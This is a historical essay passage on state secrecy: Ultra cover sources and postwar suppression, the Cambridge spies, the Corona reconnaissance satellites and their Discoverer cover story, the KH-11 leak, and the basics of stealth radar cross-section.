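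Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, was more dismissive still. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), he found no substance in claims that Ultra had been of some value during the Blitz. That seems slightly too strong, since the RAF knew about the tuning signal from a decrypt. But the story of the sacrifice is also weak because, whatever Churchill knew, defending Coventry would have revealed very little about Ultra. Britain was already jamming German beams, and British listeners had found the beams that afternoon, so the Germans could have attributed a strong defence to that discovery.

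States sometimes accept a loss to protect a source. In the 1950s, the KGB let its enemies tap cables through a tunnel in Berlin rather than expose a spy. The files on Coventry contain no such decision.

### Ships that had to be seen first

Britain did give the enemy another explanation for its attacks. The best description is in a second talk, Hinsley (1993), *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. From mid-1941 Bletchley was reading the Italian machine cipher that carried messages about supply ships bound for North Africa, so British commanders could choose which ships to attack. Before they attacked one, they sent an aircraft or submarine to where it would see the ship, without telling the crew why. The crew then radioed a sighting report, which the Germans and Italians intercepted, and only then could the attack begin.

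The reconnaissance flight was the cover source. It worked partly because the aircraft really had flown and seen the ship. The crew did not know about the decrypt, so they could not reveal it if they were captured. But arranging a sighting took time and aircraft, and a commander who could not arrange one was supposed to leave the ship alone.

By Hinsley's account, the Axis concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft there. These are round numbers from a talk given fifty years later, and Hinsley's phrase "every one of those ships" may overstate how strictly commanders followed the rule. Even so, the cover source had to account for many losses. In his 1992 lecture, Hinsley said the Axis lost up to half of the ships that sailed during the British offensive in late 1941, and 45 percent of the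 cargo in October 1942.

Germany could respond to the losses without knowing what caused them. In late 1941 it sent more aircraft and some U-boats to the Mediterranean. They suppressed the British forces on Malta so thoroughly that, for a time, Britain could make little use of the shipping decrypts, even though Ultra was still secret.

Hiding Ultra was harder in the Atlantic, because Britain at first used it mainly to steer convoys away from U-boats. A scout plane, which could explain why a warship had turned up, couldn't explain why a convoy hadn't. Germany had more U-boats at sea, yet they were finding fewer convoys. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year.

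British intelligence therefore encouraged the Germans to believe in a miraculous radar. If captured, British pilots were to tell interrogators that it could detect even a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. The British also let captured U-boat men write home from prison camp. Hinsley credits this deception with steering the German inquiries towards radar. It probably helped, but the investigators had good reason to suspect radar anyway.

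Britain used different cover sources with people who received the intelligence. Early in the war it passed off decrypts as reports from an agent called Boniface. When Britain began sending summaries to the Soviet Union in 1941, it attributed them to senior German officers passing information through Switzerland. By the end of the war such disguises were standard Allied practice. NSA's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* treats them as one of the main subjects on which the two governments had agreed rules.

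### Yamamoto and the Chicago Tribune

American commanders took a much bigger risk in April 1943. US Navy codebreakers had read a signal with the timetable for an inspection tour by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 18 April, sixteen American fighters flew several hundred miles from Guadalcanal, met his aircraft over Bougainville almost exactly when it was due, and shot it down, killing him.

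A chance patrol was unlikely to be at that spot, so far from its base, at that minute. The Americans prepared a story that coastwatchers, the Allied observers who reported on Japanese movements in the islands, had seen Yamamoto board his plane. They left it to Japan to announce his death, which it did a month later. Some Japanese officers suspected that the Americans had decoded the signal. But the Japanese Navy had changed its code at the beginning of April, and its communications staff did not believe anyone could have broken the new version in two weeks.

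The *Chicago Tribune* had come close to printing the secret the year before. On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, its front page reported that the US Navy had known about the Japanese plan in advance. The article did not mention codebreaking, but its details of the Japanese fleet closely matched a secret American dispatch based on decrypts. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had apparently seen the dispatch on the ship that brought him home from the Battle of the Coral Sea.

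The government's response drew more attention to the story. The Justice Department took the case to a grand jury in Chicago, which declined to indict anyone after the Navy refused to provide evidence about its codebreaking. A congressman who was attacking the *Tribune* then told the House of Representatives that the Navy had broken the Japanese code.

Japan changed its naval code again that summer, and some American officers blamed the newspaper. But the Japanese Navy changed its codes periodically, and no known Japanese record connects this change with the article. It also kept the same basic system, which it would probably have abandoned if it had believed the story. Perhaps nobody who mattered in Tokyo read the article or the speech, or someone did but trusted the code more than an American newspaper. Either way, the United States was lucky, because its precautions had already failed.

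### How much an ambush gives away

A calculation with invented numbers shows why codebreakers need a cover source. Suppose the enemy's staff think there is a 1 percent chance that their cipher is broken, which is odds of 1 to 99. Their opponent then carries out four successful ambushes, each three times as likely if the cipher is broken as if it is safe. Each ambush should triple the odds, so after four they are 81 to 99, which is a probability of 45 percent and high enough that a sensible staff would change the cipher.

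Now suppose a reconnaissance aircraft appears before each ambush. Such ambushes happen in any war, so each is only 1.2 times as likely if the cipher is broken as if it is secure. Four of them multiply the odds by about 2.1, and the probability that the cipher is broken rises only to about 2 percent.

Suspicion still builds up, but more slowly. At a factor of 1.2 per ambush, the staff would reach about 45 percent after 24 ambushes instead of four, so the cover source gives more time to use the secret. A single leak can wipe out that gain. If a newspaper story is 100 times as likely to appear when the cipher is broken as when it is secure, reading it once raises the staff's estimate from 1 percent to about 50 percent.

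The calculation treats each ambush as independent evidence, but real ambushes often aren't independent. Once a staff believes in a long-range radar or a well-placed traitor, it expects more ambushes, so another ambush is only weak evidence that the cipher is broken. The result also depends on the starting figure. A staff that begins with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the cipher is broken will still be below 1 percent after the four ambushes, even without any cover source. The Germans and Japanese had roughly this kind of confidence in their ciphers, and it protected the Allies even when they were careless.

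## Ultra after the war: hidden from the public, known in Moscow

While German investigators were blaming radar for their losses, the Soviet agent John Cairncross was translating decrypts at Bletchley Park. Cairncross had come first in the 1936 entrance examinations for both the Home Civil Service and the Foreign Office, and Soviet intelligence recruited him soon after he started work. He later became private secretary to a minister, then worked at Bletchley from 1942 to 1943. He confessed to an MI5 officer in 1964. *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (Markson, 2025) describes the interview record, which Britain released in 2025.

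### What Moscow's agents passed on

Cairncross met his Soviet controller, whom he knew as Robert, about once a month. He said his Bletchley material was the first to arouse Robert's "real enthusiasm", and Robert particularly wanted anything about German intentions on the Eastern Front. Cairncross admitted taking money only once, £100 for information about a German attack on a Russian town. Robert was displeased when Cairncross moved to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

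Cairncross told MI5 that he had written summaries and never handed over copies of decrypts. His interrogator considered him "not a good liar" and believed him. But NSA's *History Today* (2015) states that he gave the Soviets decrypts of Tunny, the German teleprinter cipher. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* quotes *The Mitrokhin Archive*, a book based on notes from KGB files, which counts his decrypts as "documentary material". Soviet codebreakers could have used the exact wording of decrypts as cribs for German messages they had intercepted themselves. Moscow would have learned even from summaries that Britain was reading German ciphers.

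Other Soviet agents saw Ultra too. Leo Long worked in the War Office section that studied the German Army, and passed what he learned to Anthony Blunt in MI5. Kim Philby was in MI6's counter-intelligence section, which received the decrypts it needed. Cairncross joined the same section after he left Bletchley. Their confessions are a poor guide to how much Ultra these men passed on. According to The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*, Philby's written statement of 1963 stopped at 1940, and the officer who questioned Blunt in 1964 thought he was still holding something back.

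Compartmentation gave Britain some protection. Cairncross wrote that he never got to know anyone at Bletchley except his immediate colleagues, and he barely knew Alan Turing, who had led the work on naval Enigma. He probably couldn't have told Moscow much about how the bombes worked. But compartmentation could not keep the decrypts from him, because his job was to translate them.

The Soviet Union had also recruited its agents before they had access to secrets. In the 1930s, one of its officers in Britain noticed that the government hired heavily from the elite universities, so he looked for recruits at Cambridge. Cairncross had worked in government for six years by the time he reached Bletchley, while the agents Germany sent during the war had no such careers.

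### Kursk, and how far Stalin trusted the decrypts

In July 1943 Germany attacked the Soviet forces around Kursk, who had spent months preparing deep defences. The NSA thinks Cairncross's information most likely made those preparations possible. Weapons and Warfare's *Germany Army in the East Late 1942 Mid 1943 Part III* (2021) gives him less credit. Stalin decided on 12 April to let the Germans attack first, three days before Hitler signed the order for the offensive. Bletchley's material may have influenced that decision but was not definite enough to settle it. Later messages were more useful, because the Soviet General Staff learned about German preparations from them while it was planning the defence. Decrypts of German Air Force messages may also have helped the Soviets choose which airfields to bomb before the battle.

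Moscow had other sources. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, a correspondent disputed a reviewer's claim that Cairncross had supplied the information that won the battle, noting that Rudolf Roessler, an anti-Nazi German journalist, had been sending the Soviets detailed reports on German units long before. Roessler worked from Switzerland, and some writers believe that Britain secretly fed Ultra to Moscow through his network. Coldspur's *Sonia's Radio* examines this theory, which the British official histories rejected and nobody has proved.

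Britain also sent Stalin intelligence openly, but disguised its origin. Decrypts in the spring of 1941 showed that Hitler would attack the Soviet Union next (Gilbert, 2013). Churchill warned Stalin, who rebuffed him, and Deutsch thinks Stalin paid little attention to most of what London sent later. The NSA notes that the stolen material was more detailed than Churchill's warnings about Kursk and that Stalin trusted information from covert channels more. But Soviet intelligence headquarters suspected for a time that its Cambridge agents were British plants, partly because they delivered so much.

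Britain had good reasons for not telling its Soviet ally about Ultra. Soviet ciphers were weak. The Germans decrypted Soviet messages and passed on the contents in their own cipher, which Bletchley broke, and the British sometimes learned more about Soviet forces this way than Moscow would tell them. The Germans were also overrunning Soviet command posts and capturing whole staffs. Once Cairncross began reporting to Moscow, Britain was unknowingly exposed to the risk it had refused to take, because Ultra's secrecy from Germany now depended partly on how carefully Moscow handled what he gave it.

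### How Britain managed the history of the war

In July 1945 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee told the Chiefs of Staff that the existence of Ultra should "NEVER be disclosed". *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) uses government files to reconstruct how officials tried to keep the secret. The officials were not optimistic, because anyone who compared German and British records would see that Allied commanders had reacted too quickly to have relied on spies.

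The officials concluded that, besides locking up the files, they had to give the public a convincing history that left out Ultra. They told the official historians the secret, made them sign a document about hiding it, and arranged for others to check their drafts. By November 1947 the Naval Intelligence Department was screening several naval histories. Britain made similar arrangements with the Commonwealth and the United States.

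Churchill willingly left Ultra out of his memoirs, but he wanted to print wartime telegrams word for word. GCHQ, as Bletchley's organisation was now called, feared that the Russians could use them as cribs to read other messages in the same ciphers. The head of MI6 raised this with him over dinner in June 1948. Churchill was "not impressed" but agreed to paraphrase the telegrams.

Other authors had less room to bargain. In 1953 the former naval intelligence officer Ewen Montagu published *The Man Who Never Was*, about a corpse that the British had floated ashore in Spain with false invasion plans. He left out Ultra, which was how Britain knew that the Germans believed the plans. As late as 1968 Donald McLachlan had to cut references to Ultra from a book on naval intelligence, which was published with asterisks in their place.

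The asterisks should have aroused curiosity, and so should the inquiry into Pearl Harbor, which revealed in 1946 that the United States had read Japanese diplomatic ciphers. The British government expected historians to ask about German ciphers next, but few did. The historian Herbert Butterfield came closest to a public warning in 1951, when he wrote that governments press on historians "the key to all the drawers but one". Aldrich thinks Butterfield probably knew about Ultra.

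### Why thousands of people kept quiet

Campbell points out in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that Winterbotham had sworn Bletchley recruits to lifelong secrecy, and the Official Secrets Act allowed the government to prosecute anyone who talked. In practice, the threat of prosecution deterred influential people least. Duff Cooper, a former minister, published a lightly fictionalised version of the corpse operation in 1950, and the government took no action. When the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman wanted to publish his account of the Double-Cross system, MI5 and MI6 pressed for his prosecution. The Foreign Secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, a former student of Masterman's, refused, and later said they must have been mad to want to lock up "the best amateur spin bowler in England". The book appeared in 1972.

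Most veterans had no such friends, and compartmentation had left many of them with little to tell. An engineer who repaired Colossus, the electronic machine that Bletchley used against Tunny, recalled in The Record that "what the machine was actually doing was not for me to know". Fear of prosecution, loyalty and ignorance all helped keep the secret, and it is now impossible to say how much each contributed.

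GCHQ kept 50 bombes and 20 Enigmas "against a rainy day" and scrapped them only in 1959, according to War History Online's *Code-Breaking Machines Were Not Destroyed After WWII As Previously Believed*. People had long believed that Churchill ordered all the codebreaking machines destroyed. The 50 bombes were about a quarter of the 211 that The National Museum of Computing says Britain built, and some of them kept running after the war. GCHQ dismantled eight of the ten Colossus machines. Some engineers took home parts and circuit diagrams, which later helped others build a replica.

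### The books that came before Winterbotham's

The secret was in print before Winterbotham published it. In 1967 the Polish historian Władysław Kozaczuk revealed in *Bitwa o tajemnice* ("Battle for Secrets") that Polish mathematicians had broken Enigma before the war. The same year, David Kahn's *The Codebreakers*, a long English-language history of codebreaking, reported that the Soviets had cracked Enigma messages by 1942. Deutsch writes that Kahn listed no Western successes against the machine. But *Postwar disclosures* (2009) quotes a passage about a captured U-boat in which Kahn mentions briefly that reading Enigma had required "machines that filled several buildings". Ladislas Farago's *The Game of the Foxes* gave a garbled account in 1971.

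The French officer Gustave Bertrand told much more in his 1973 book *Enigma*. Deutsch thinks Bertrand left Winterbotham little to reveal, and Bertrand was far more reliable on the original break into Enigma. But he wrote in French, and few people in Britain or America noticed the book. Readers had dismissed earlier articles in French and German journals because they mixed the truth with dubious sensational claims. A foreign intelligence service would presumably have read these accounts more carefully than the British public did.

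By then the British government was preparing to give up the secret. In 1968 it cut the closure period for most records from 50 years to 30 and planned to release some of the codebreaking files soon after 1972. Philby published his mocking memoirs the same year, and senior officials wanted to use British intelligence's wartime successes to restore its reputation. In 1969 they began planning the official history that Hinsley and a team eventually wrote. They also knew that the journalist Anthony Cave Brown was close to the story. A Cabinet Office official had written in 1966 that Cave Brown "needs to be watched like a hawk".

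Officials relaxed the ban in the spring of 1974, and Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* came out that year. Some in the intelligence services had opposed publication, but the government chose not to stop it. The public learned of Ultra 29 years after the war, but Moscow had known of it since 1942 or 1943.

### Colossus and Tunny

Winterbotham's book revealed very little about machines. *Ultra revelations* (Randell, 2017) quotes his only reference to computers, which described a bronze-coloured face like "some Eastern Goddess". Because Winterbotham had no technical training, much of what Britain still wanted to hide stayed secret.

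Randell, a computer scientist, had already asked the government to declassify Colossus, and the publicity gave him an excuse to ask again. The government released part of the story and in July 1975 allowed him to investigate the rest. In 1976 he told a conference at Los Alamos how Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, had led the construction of a series of electronic computers for Bletchley. The codebreakers' technical report on Tunny, written in 1945, remained secret until 2000. Britain thus revealed first that it had read German ciphers, then that it had built electronic machines to do it, and only much later the detailed methods.

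### Explanations for the long silence

The best-documented reason for the secrecy is that Britain wanted to use the same skills against other countries. GCHQ argued in 1945 that it had to protect codebreaking for use against "future enemies". Nearly thirty years later Louis Tordella, a former deputy director of the NSA, made a similar argument in a secret review of F.W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*. He thought it "most helpful" that the book was so bad. But it still gave other governments an idea of what British and American codebreakers could do in the 1940s. They might work out how much modern computers had added since, and several "lucrative targets" might then improve their ciphers.

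The Soviet Union was the most important of these future enemies, and Cairncross had already told it about Ultra. MI5 knew this by 1964, when he confessed. His confession removed much of the original justification for the secrecy, but the ban lasted another ten years. It still had some purpose, since many other governments had not had a spy at Bletchley.

A second reason for keeping Ultra secret appears in the files of 1945. GCHQ feared that if Germans learned about Ultra, they would say they had not been "well and fairly beaten" and would revive the kind of betrayal myth that had followed the First World War. Officials still gave this reason when they told the historian Michael Howard about Ultra in 1958. Deutsch adds that the Western governments feared accusations of disloyalty for having withheld Ultra from the Soviet Union. This is plausible, but he cites no document from the time that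 shows it influenced the decision.

A more popular explanation is that Britain gave or sold captured Enigmas to former colonies and other governments, and kept quiet so it could read their messages. Aldrich reports a milder version, in which African and other governments were still using Enigmas or similar machines after the war, and the secret lost its value in the 1970s as the machines wore out. His source is a talk Kahn gave in Oxford in 2002.

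There is very little evidence that Britain supplied the machines. ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* reports that the Enigma specialist Mark Baldwin found several books that repeated the story but none that proved it. When he asked an online audience that included many other specialists, they could name only 30 machines that ended up in Israel and one that came from Argentina. Hardly any Enigmas from Africa or the Middle East have appeared in museums or auctions, even though collectors now pay very high prices for Enigmas.

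It is more credible that somebody was still using Enigma-type machines. Dealers advertised Enigmas in the 1950s, so a government could have bought one without Britain's help, and Switzerland used its own version for decades. GCHQ also kept bombes after the war, which answers the common objection that Britain no longer had the means to read the traffic. *The Last Days of the Enigma* (Kvetkas, 2025) describes the final run of the American bombes and refers to the Berlin tunnel, which tapped East German cables in the mid-1950s. That suggests there was still Enigma traffic to read ten years after the war. It does not show that African governments were sending any in 1970, and nobody has yet documented which ones did, with which model, or until when.

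## Corona: reconnaissance satellites behind a scientific cover program

The United States launched its first reconnaissance satellites, code-named Corona, on large rockets from the coast of California, with reporters watching from the dunes. The satellites photographed the Soviet Union and other countries from August 1960 to May 1972, on orbits that other states could track. Unlike Britain, which could keep its codebreaking inside guarded buildings, the US government couldn't hide the launches, so it gave a false account of their purpose.

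### How the system worked

The Air Force first wanted a satellite that would develop its film in orbit, scan it and send the pictures down by radio. The radio links of the time could not transmit enough pictures during the few minutes when a low satellite was in range of a ground station. Corona, the simpler fallback, dropped the film itself back to Earth.

A Thor missile carried the satellite most of the way up. A second rocket stage, the Agena, put it into orbit and stayed attached to hold the camera steady. The rocket flew south over the Pacific to reach an orbit over the poles, about 100 nautical miles up. Each orbit took about 90 minutes, and because the Earth turned underneath, each pass crossed the Soviet Union farther west than the one before. The panoramic camera scanned through 70 degrees at right angles to the line of flight, exposing a long strip of film. From that height, one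 strip covered ground about 140 nautical miles across.

The exposed film wound into a capsule at the front of the satellite. At the end of the mission, the capsule separated, spun to stay stable and fired a small rocket to drop out of orbit. It came through the atmosphere behind a heat shield and opened a parachute. Near Hawaii, a cargo plane trailing a trapeze-like rig snagged the parachute, and the crew winched the capsule in. According to the spaceflight history blog Drew Ex Machina, the planners preferred to catch it in the air because a Soviet submarine might reach a floating capsule before the US Navy did.

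The engineers needed more than a year and a half to make all this work. Rockets and cameras failed, and capsules came down in the wrong place. On 18 August 1960, three and a half months after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, a mission finally succeeded from launch to mid-air catch. Its film covered 1.65 million square nautical miles and showed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

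### Moving the project out of sight

The film-return satellite began as part of WS-117L, a partly public Air Force project. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American press connected WS-117L with reconnaissance and called it "Big Brother" and "Spy in the Sky". President Eisenhower approved Corona in February 1958. He told the Air Force to pretend to cancel the film-return work and secretly hand it to the CIA, according to *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which later ran the satellites. The CIA had special powers to sign contracts without publicity.

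To explain the rockets, the Pentagon's research agency announced Discoverer on 3 December 1958 as a programme to test spaceflight technology, study conditions in space and bring animals back alive. Some of this was real. The Air Force gave up a plan to fly rhesus monkeys when India, where the animal is sacred, objected. It launched four mice on Discoverer 3 instead, but they were lost when the satellite failed to reach orbit.

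The cover story also had to account for details that looked odd in a scientific programme. Quest's *50 Years of Satellite Reconnaissance and the First Successful Film Capture* (2010) lists some of the explanations. Officials could say that the satellites were launched from California because Cape Canaveral was too crowded, that they flew in polar orbits because the Californian base's safety rules required it, and that they flew low because American rockets were too weak to go higher. If an outsider working on Discoverer noticed the camera, officials could say that it observed the stars or checked the satellite's stability. Meanwhile the Air Force continued its radio-transmission project, soon renamed Samos, and admitted that it was a reconnaissance experiment.

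### Who worked on Corona, and what they knew

Lockheed, the main contractor, had a core team of about 30 people working on the payload. Its total eventually grew to about 300, and each subcontractor assigned roughly 50, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (1995). With five main suppliers, that would make some 550 people in industry, compared with more than 10,000 at Bletchley Park and its outstations. The figure leaves out launch crews, pilots and the analysts who studied the pictures. Few of the hundreds involved knew the programme's real purpose and extent.

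James Plummer, who managed the work at Lockheed, described Corona as a special access program, meaning that access was restricted more tightly than its classification level alone required. He modelled it on Lockheed's Skunk Works, the workshop that later built stealth aircraft. When something broke, his team described the fault to a specialist in general terms without saying what the equipment was for. This made some problems harder to solve. For example, engineers had to choose exterior coatings that would keep the inside of the satellite at the right temperature, but Plummer's team could not tell them what was inside.

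Few officials in the Pentagon had clearance either. Plummer once had to brief a senior Army research official without clearance, and he dodged one question after another. The official then telephoned Plummer's boss, a friend, and asked who the idiot was.

The government kept the satellites and their photographs in separate security systems, each with its own code words. It also gave the programme a series of dull names, including Program 162, Program 241 and Program 75, to use with people who were not supposed to know about it. Perry (1973), in *A History of Satellite Reconnaissance*, an official history produced in five copies, admits that the names were more confusing than intended. An instruction to keep the first photographs secret became so garbled as it was passed down that workers took it as an order to destroy the capsule that had brought back the pictures, so they smashed it to pieces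 and threw it away.

People working on Corona kept it secret from their families. Ingard Clausen, who first managed work on the capsule at General Electric, recalls in Clausen and Miller (2012) that his wife wanted to build a bomb shelter in their basement in 1960. He refused without telling her why.

### East German radio and the Spitsbergen capsule

Discoverer I took off on 28 February 1959. Two days later an East German radio commentator told listeners that its purpose was to spy on the Soviet Union. *Discoverer I Points Up U.S. War Aims* (Seidel, 1959), a CIA translation of the broadcast, describes film cameras and infrared detectors that would measure the positions of Soviet towns, power stations and industrial areas as rocket targets.

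Seidel was right about the programme but wrong about Discoverer I, which carried no camera and had probably crashed near the South Pole before he spoke. His talk gives no sign of a leak from inside Corona. He said the Pentagon had revealed that the satellite was military, and the mixture of television, film and infrared equipment he described sounds like a guess based on American newspaper reports on WS-117L. A hostile commentator could work out the programme's purpose without help from a spy.

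Six weeks later the Soviet Union had a chance to get some of the hardware. Discoverer 2 reached orbit on 13 April, but a mistake in resetting its timer released the capsule at the wrong time, and the capsule came down near the Norwegian islands of Spitsbergen. People in the Norwegian settlement of Longyearbyen reportedly saw the parachute. Three Soviet coal-mining settlements were nearby. The Americans got Norway's permission for a discreet search and found nothing.

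According to Quest, the Soviets may well have recovered the capsule, but Drew Ex Machina finds no sign of this in the available records. If they did, they would have learned something about American heat shields but little about reconnaissance. The capsule held no film, only "mechanical mice" built to produce biomedical data, which would have supported the cover story.

### From a cover story to near-total silence

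The scientific cover was easier to maintain while the programme kept failing. Once capsules began to return regularly, scientists wanted to know when Discoverer would carry their experiments, or at least when they would see the results from earlier flights. Perry writes that placating them became "particularly awkward". Managers also remembered the U-2 and had reason to avoid being caught in another lie. In May 1960 the government had said that the plane was studying the weather, and the Soviets had then revealed that they had captured the pilot.

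So the government began to say less. The Air Force announced two launches from California in November and December 1961 without describing either satellite or its orbit, and neither appeared in President Kennedy's supposedly complete list of launches. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, was then sponsoring a resolution that asked all countries to register their launches. The British magazine *Flight* pointed out the contradiction in March 1962. On 3 April Stevenson conceded an "inadvertent omission" and added one of the missing launches.

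A classified Defense Department directive of 23 March 1962 banned all mention of the names of military satellites, including Discoverer and Samos. Perry counts Discoverer XXXVII, launched in January, as the last flight to use the name, though *Flight* recorded a Discoverer 38 in February. The Air Force announced subsequent Corona flights only as Defense Department satellites, in the same words it used for every other military launch.

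Because of the blackout, the magazine *Flight* struggled to find the date, rocket and launch site of some Air Force flights when it compiled a table of spacecraft that summer. An official NASA report gave one satellite a launch date one day after the date it came down. But the magazine doubted that the secrecy had much military value, since the Soviet Union could surely observe the satellites, and someone in Britain had already observed at least one.

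The silence also didn't stop people from saying what the satellites did. In March 1962 the *Daily Mirror* reported that a Discoverer had spent four days photographing Soviet rocket bases, and that an aircraft had caught the results in a giant "butterfly net". In June 1963, more than a year into the blackout, the *Guardian*'s science correspondent reported five secret launches in about a week and deduced that two of the satellites might be for reconnaissance. The physicist Ralph Lapp, who had worked on the atomic bomb, told a college audience in North Carolina, apparently in the 1960s, that American satellites took excellent photographs of Soviet missile sites and parachuted the film to Earth in capsules.

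These accounts described the satellites' purpose much more accurately than their technical details. Corona's early cameras could show a heavy bomber but not a lorry, though the *Mirror* thought they could show parked vehicles from 300 miles up. Lapp gave the latest satellite six capsules, though no Corona had more than two, and said the cameras photographed strips 70 miles wide, about half the width that the Corona camera's angle implies. *Flight* supposed that the Discoverers were carrying equipment from Samos. These details would not have helped a Soviet engineer much, but a Soviet general could have learned from the newspapers to expect satellite photography.

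In 1964 a capsule carrying film came down in Venezuela after ground controllers had failed to bring it back on command. Farm workers found it that July near La Fría, close to the Colombian border, and American officials eventually collected it. For some weeks, a piece of one of America's most secret programmes had been lying in the open, where the Soviets could have bought it if they had known it was there. They could have learned from the capsule how the Americans recovered film, and from any legible frames how sharp the pictures were.

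### What stayed hidden until 1995

Corona's best-kept secret was its performance. At first the camera could make out objects 35 to 40 feet across, and by the end it could make out objects 6 to 10 feet across. The first and last models both had a focal length of 24 inches. From 100 nautical miles up, a lens of that focal length produces an image 0.04 millimetres long of a 40-foot object, and one 0.006 millimetres long of a 6-foot object. If the height stayed the same, nearly all the improvement came from finer film, better optics and a steadier satellite. Soviet radar operators could measure the orbit but none of these things. Even if Soviet engineers had guessed the focal length from the size of the rocket, they could have been wrong about the resolution by a factor of six.

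The government also hid how much ground the satellites covered. The early satellites carried ten pounds of film and stayed in orbit for about a day. Later ones carried up to 160 pounds in two capsules, and by the end a mission could last 19 days and photograph 8.4 million square nautical miles. Over the whole programme, Corona photographed 510 million square nautical miles, counting repeated coverage. The Soviets could calculate when a satellite would pass over a base, but they couldn't tell from that whether the camera was on or whether cloud had spoiled the picture, as it often did.

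The CIA and the Defense Department set up the NRO, the organisation behind the satellites, in September 1961, and the government did not admit that it existed until September 1992.

The existence of satellite photography was a much less closely kept secret. President Johnson remarked in 1967 that because of it "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has". President Carter officially acknowledged photographic reconnaissance satellites in 1978. The Corona pictures remained classified until 1995, although the last Corona satellite had flown in 1972.

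Ruffner (1996), in *Declassification's Great Leap Forward*, explains what delayed the release of Corona's photographs. By early 1994 a task force from the intelligence agencies had concluded that publishing them would not threaten national security. Officials worried about admitting that the United States had photographed friendly countries, and about suspicions of domestic spying, because the satellites had also photographed American territory. Above all, they feared that people would use freedom-of-information requests to obtain information about later satellites. In June the lawyers decided that only the president could declassify a satellite system. On 22 February 1995 President Clinton signed an order releasing about 800,000 photographs. Intelligence reports based on the photographs needed separate approval.

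None of those objections concerned keeping Corona's capabilities from Moscow. The Soviet Union had been flying its own film-return satellites since 1962, so its engineers knew from experience what such a camera could do and could probably estimate Corona's resolution far better than the British press could. There is no well-known case of a spy selling Corona's designs or photographs, but Soviet archives would be the place to look for one. The 35 years usually quoted for Corona is how long the US government kept the details from the public, and it is unknown how long it kept them from the Soviet Union.

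### What the secrecy bought

Corona's managers had a military reason for hiding the cameras. If the Soviets knew about them, they could set up dummies on the ground to mislead the Americans. In 1959 Seidel boasted that the Soviet Union had arranged its industry since the war with air attack in mind, and that Discoverer's most important targets would stay hidden. The Soviet military later warned its units when American satellites were due, so that they could cover equipment or stop work. These measures show that the Soviets knew the satellites were taking pictures and roughly when, but not that they knew how small an object the cameras could detect, which they would have needed to know to decide what was worth covering.

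Concealment did not work well against Corona in any case. The Air & Space Forces Association credits the satellites with finding all the Soviet missile complexes and every class of Soviet submarine. Many of these were too big to hide between passes. Lapp thought the satellites had ended a Soviet strategy that relied on "having a walled country".

After seeing the first Corona pictures, Eisenhower reportedly ordered everything about them kept secret so that the Soviet Union would not object. The U-2 flights give some support to the idea that a government can tolerate an intrusion more easily when it is not forced to respond in public. Soviet radar had tracked the planes from their first flights in 1956, but the overflights continued for almost four years and ended only when one of them became a public scandal.

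*Flight* drew the opposite lesson from the U-2 and called the unannounced launches "brinkmanship in space". It found the parallel with the spy plane "too close for comfort" and thought the American attitude dangerous for world politics as well as for science. The Soviets objected to the satellites themselves. In 1962 they proposed at the United Nations that countries ban the use of satellites to gather intelligence, but they dropped the demand the following year. By then they had their own reconnaissance satellites, which they passed off as scientific under the name Cosmos. A ban would have applied to these too, and shooting down a satellite was difficult and dangerous. These reasons probably explain Soviet tolerance better than American silence does, although the silence may have made it easier for Moscow to change its mind. In the arms control agreements of May 1972, the two governments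 promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered satellites without naming them.

Secrecy also let Lockheed work fast. Plummer recalled that his team could make a decision at two in the morning and have the part in the workshop that afternoon, because hardly anyone outside the programme could question it. This speed came from having few overseers, so it would have been just as valuable if the Soviets had known everything.

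### The KH-11 manual

A spy betrayed the secrets of the KH-11, a later American satellite, within about 15 months of its first flight in December 1976. The KH-11 sent pictures to the ground by radio almost as soon as it took them, as the Air Force had wanted a satellite to do in the 1950s, so it dropped no capsules. By several accounts, the Soviets had not realised before the leak that it was a photographic satellite, and did not hide equipment when it passed overhead.

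William Kampiles, a junior officer in the CIA's operations centre, took a copy of the satellite's technical manual when he left the agency in late 1977. Early the next year he sold it to a Soviet military intelligence officer in Athens for $3,000. An American court sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

The manual described the KH-11's capabilities and limits, the kind of information that Corona's managers had protected best. The CIA had given copies to people who used the satellite's pictures as well as to those who built it, so a 22-year-old in a junior post could walk out with one. But the manual did not give the Soviets the satellite itself, and they launched their first one with comparable electronic imaging at the end of 1982, almost five years after Kampiles's visit to Athens.

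## Stealth aircraft: a known idea with hidden details

In early 1978, when William Kampiles sold the KH-11 manual in Athens, Lockheed was secretly test-flying the first aircraft built mainly to evade radar. The Soviet Union already knew the Americans were working on the idea, and a Soviet physicist had published an important part of the theory. The details of shape, materials and manufacture were harder to get.

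### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. Each pulse spreads out as it travels, so the energy reaching an aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The echo weakens in the same way on its return, so its strength at the radar falls with the fourth power of the distance. The echo's strength is also proportional to the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how large the aircraft appears to radar, expressed as an area. Because a radar needs a minimum echo strength to detect an aircraft, its detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section.

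Even a large cut in radar cross-section has a fairly small effect on detection range. *Stealth Technology*, a press article from the early 1980s, gives cross-sections of 100 square metres for the old B-52 bomber, 10 for the first version of the B-1 and less than 1 for the second. If a radar could detect a B-52 at 300 kilometres, cutting the cross-section a hundredfold, to 1 square metre, would reduce that range only to about 95 kilometres.

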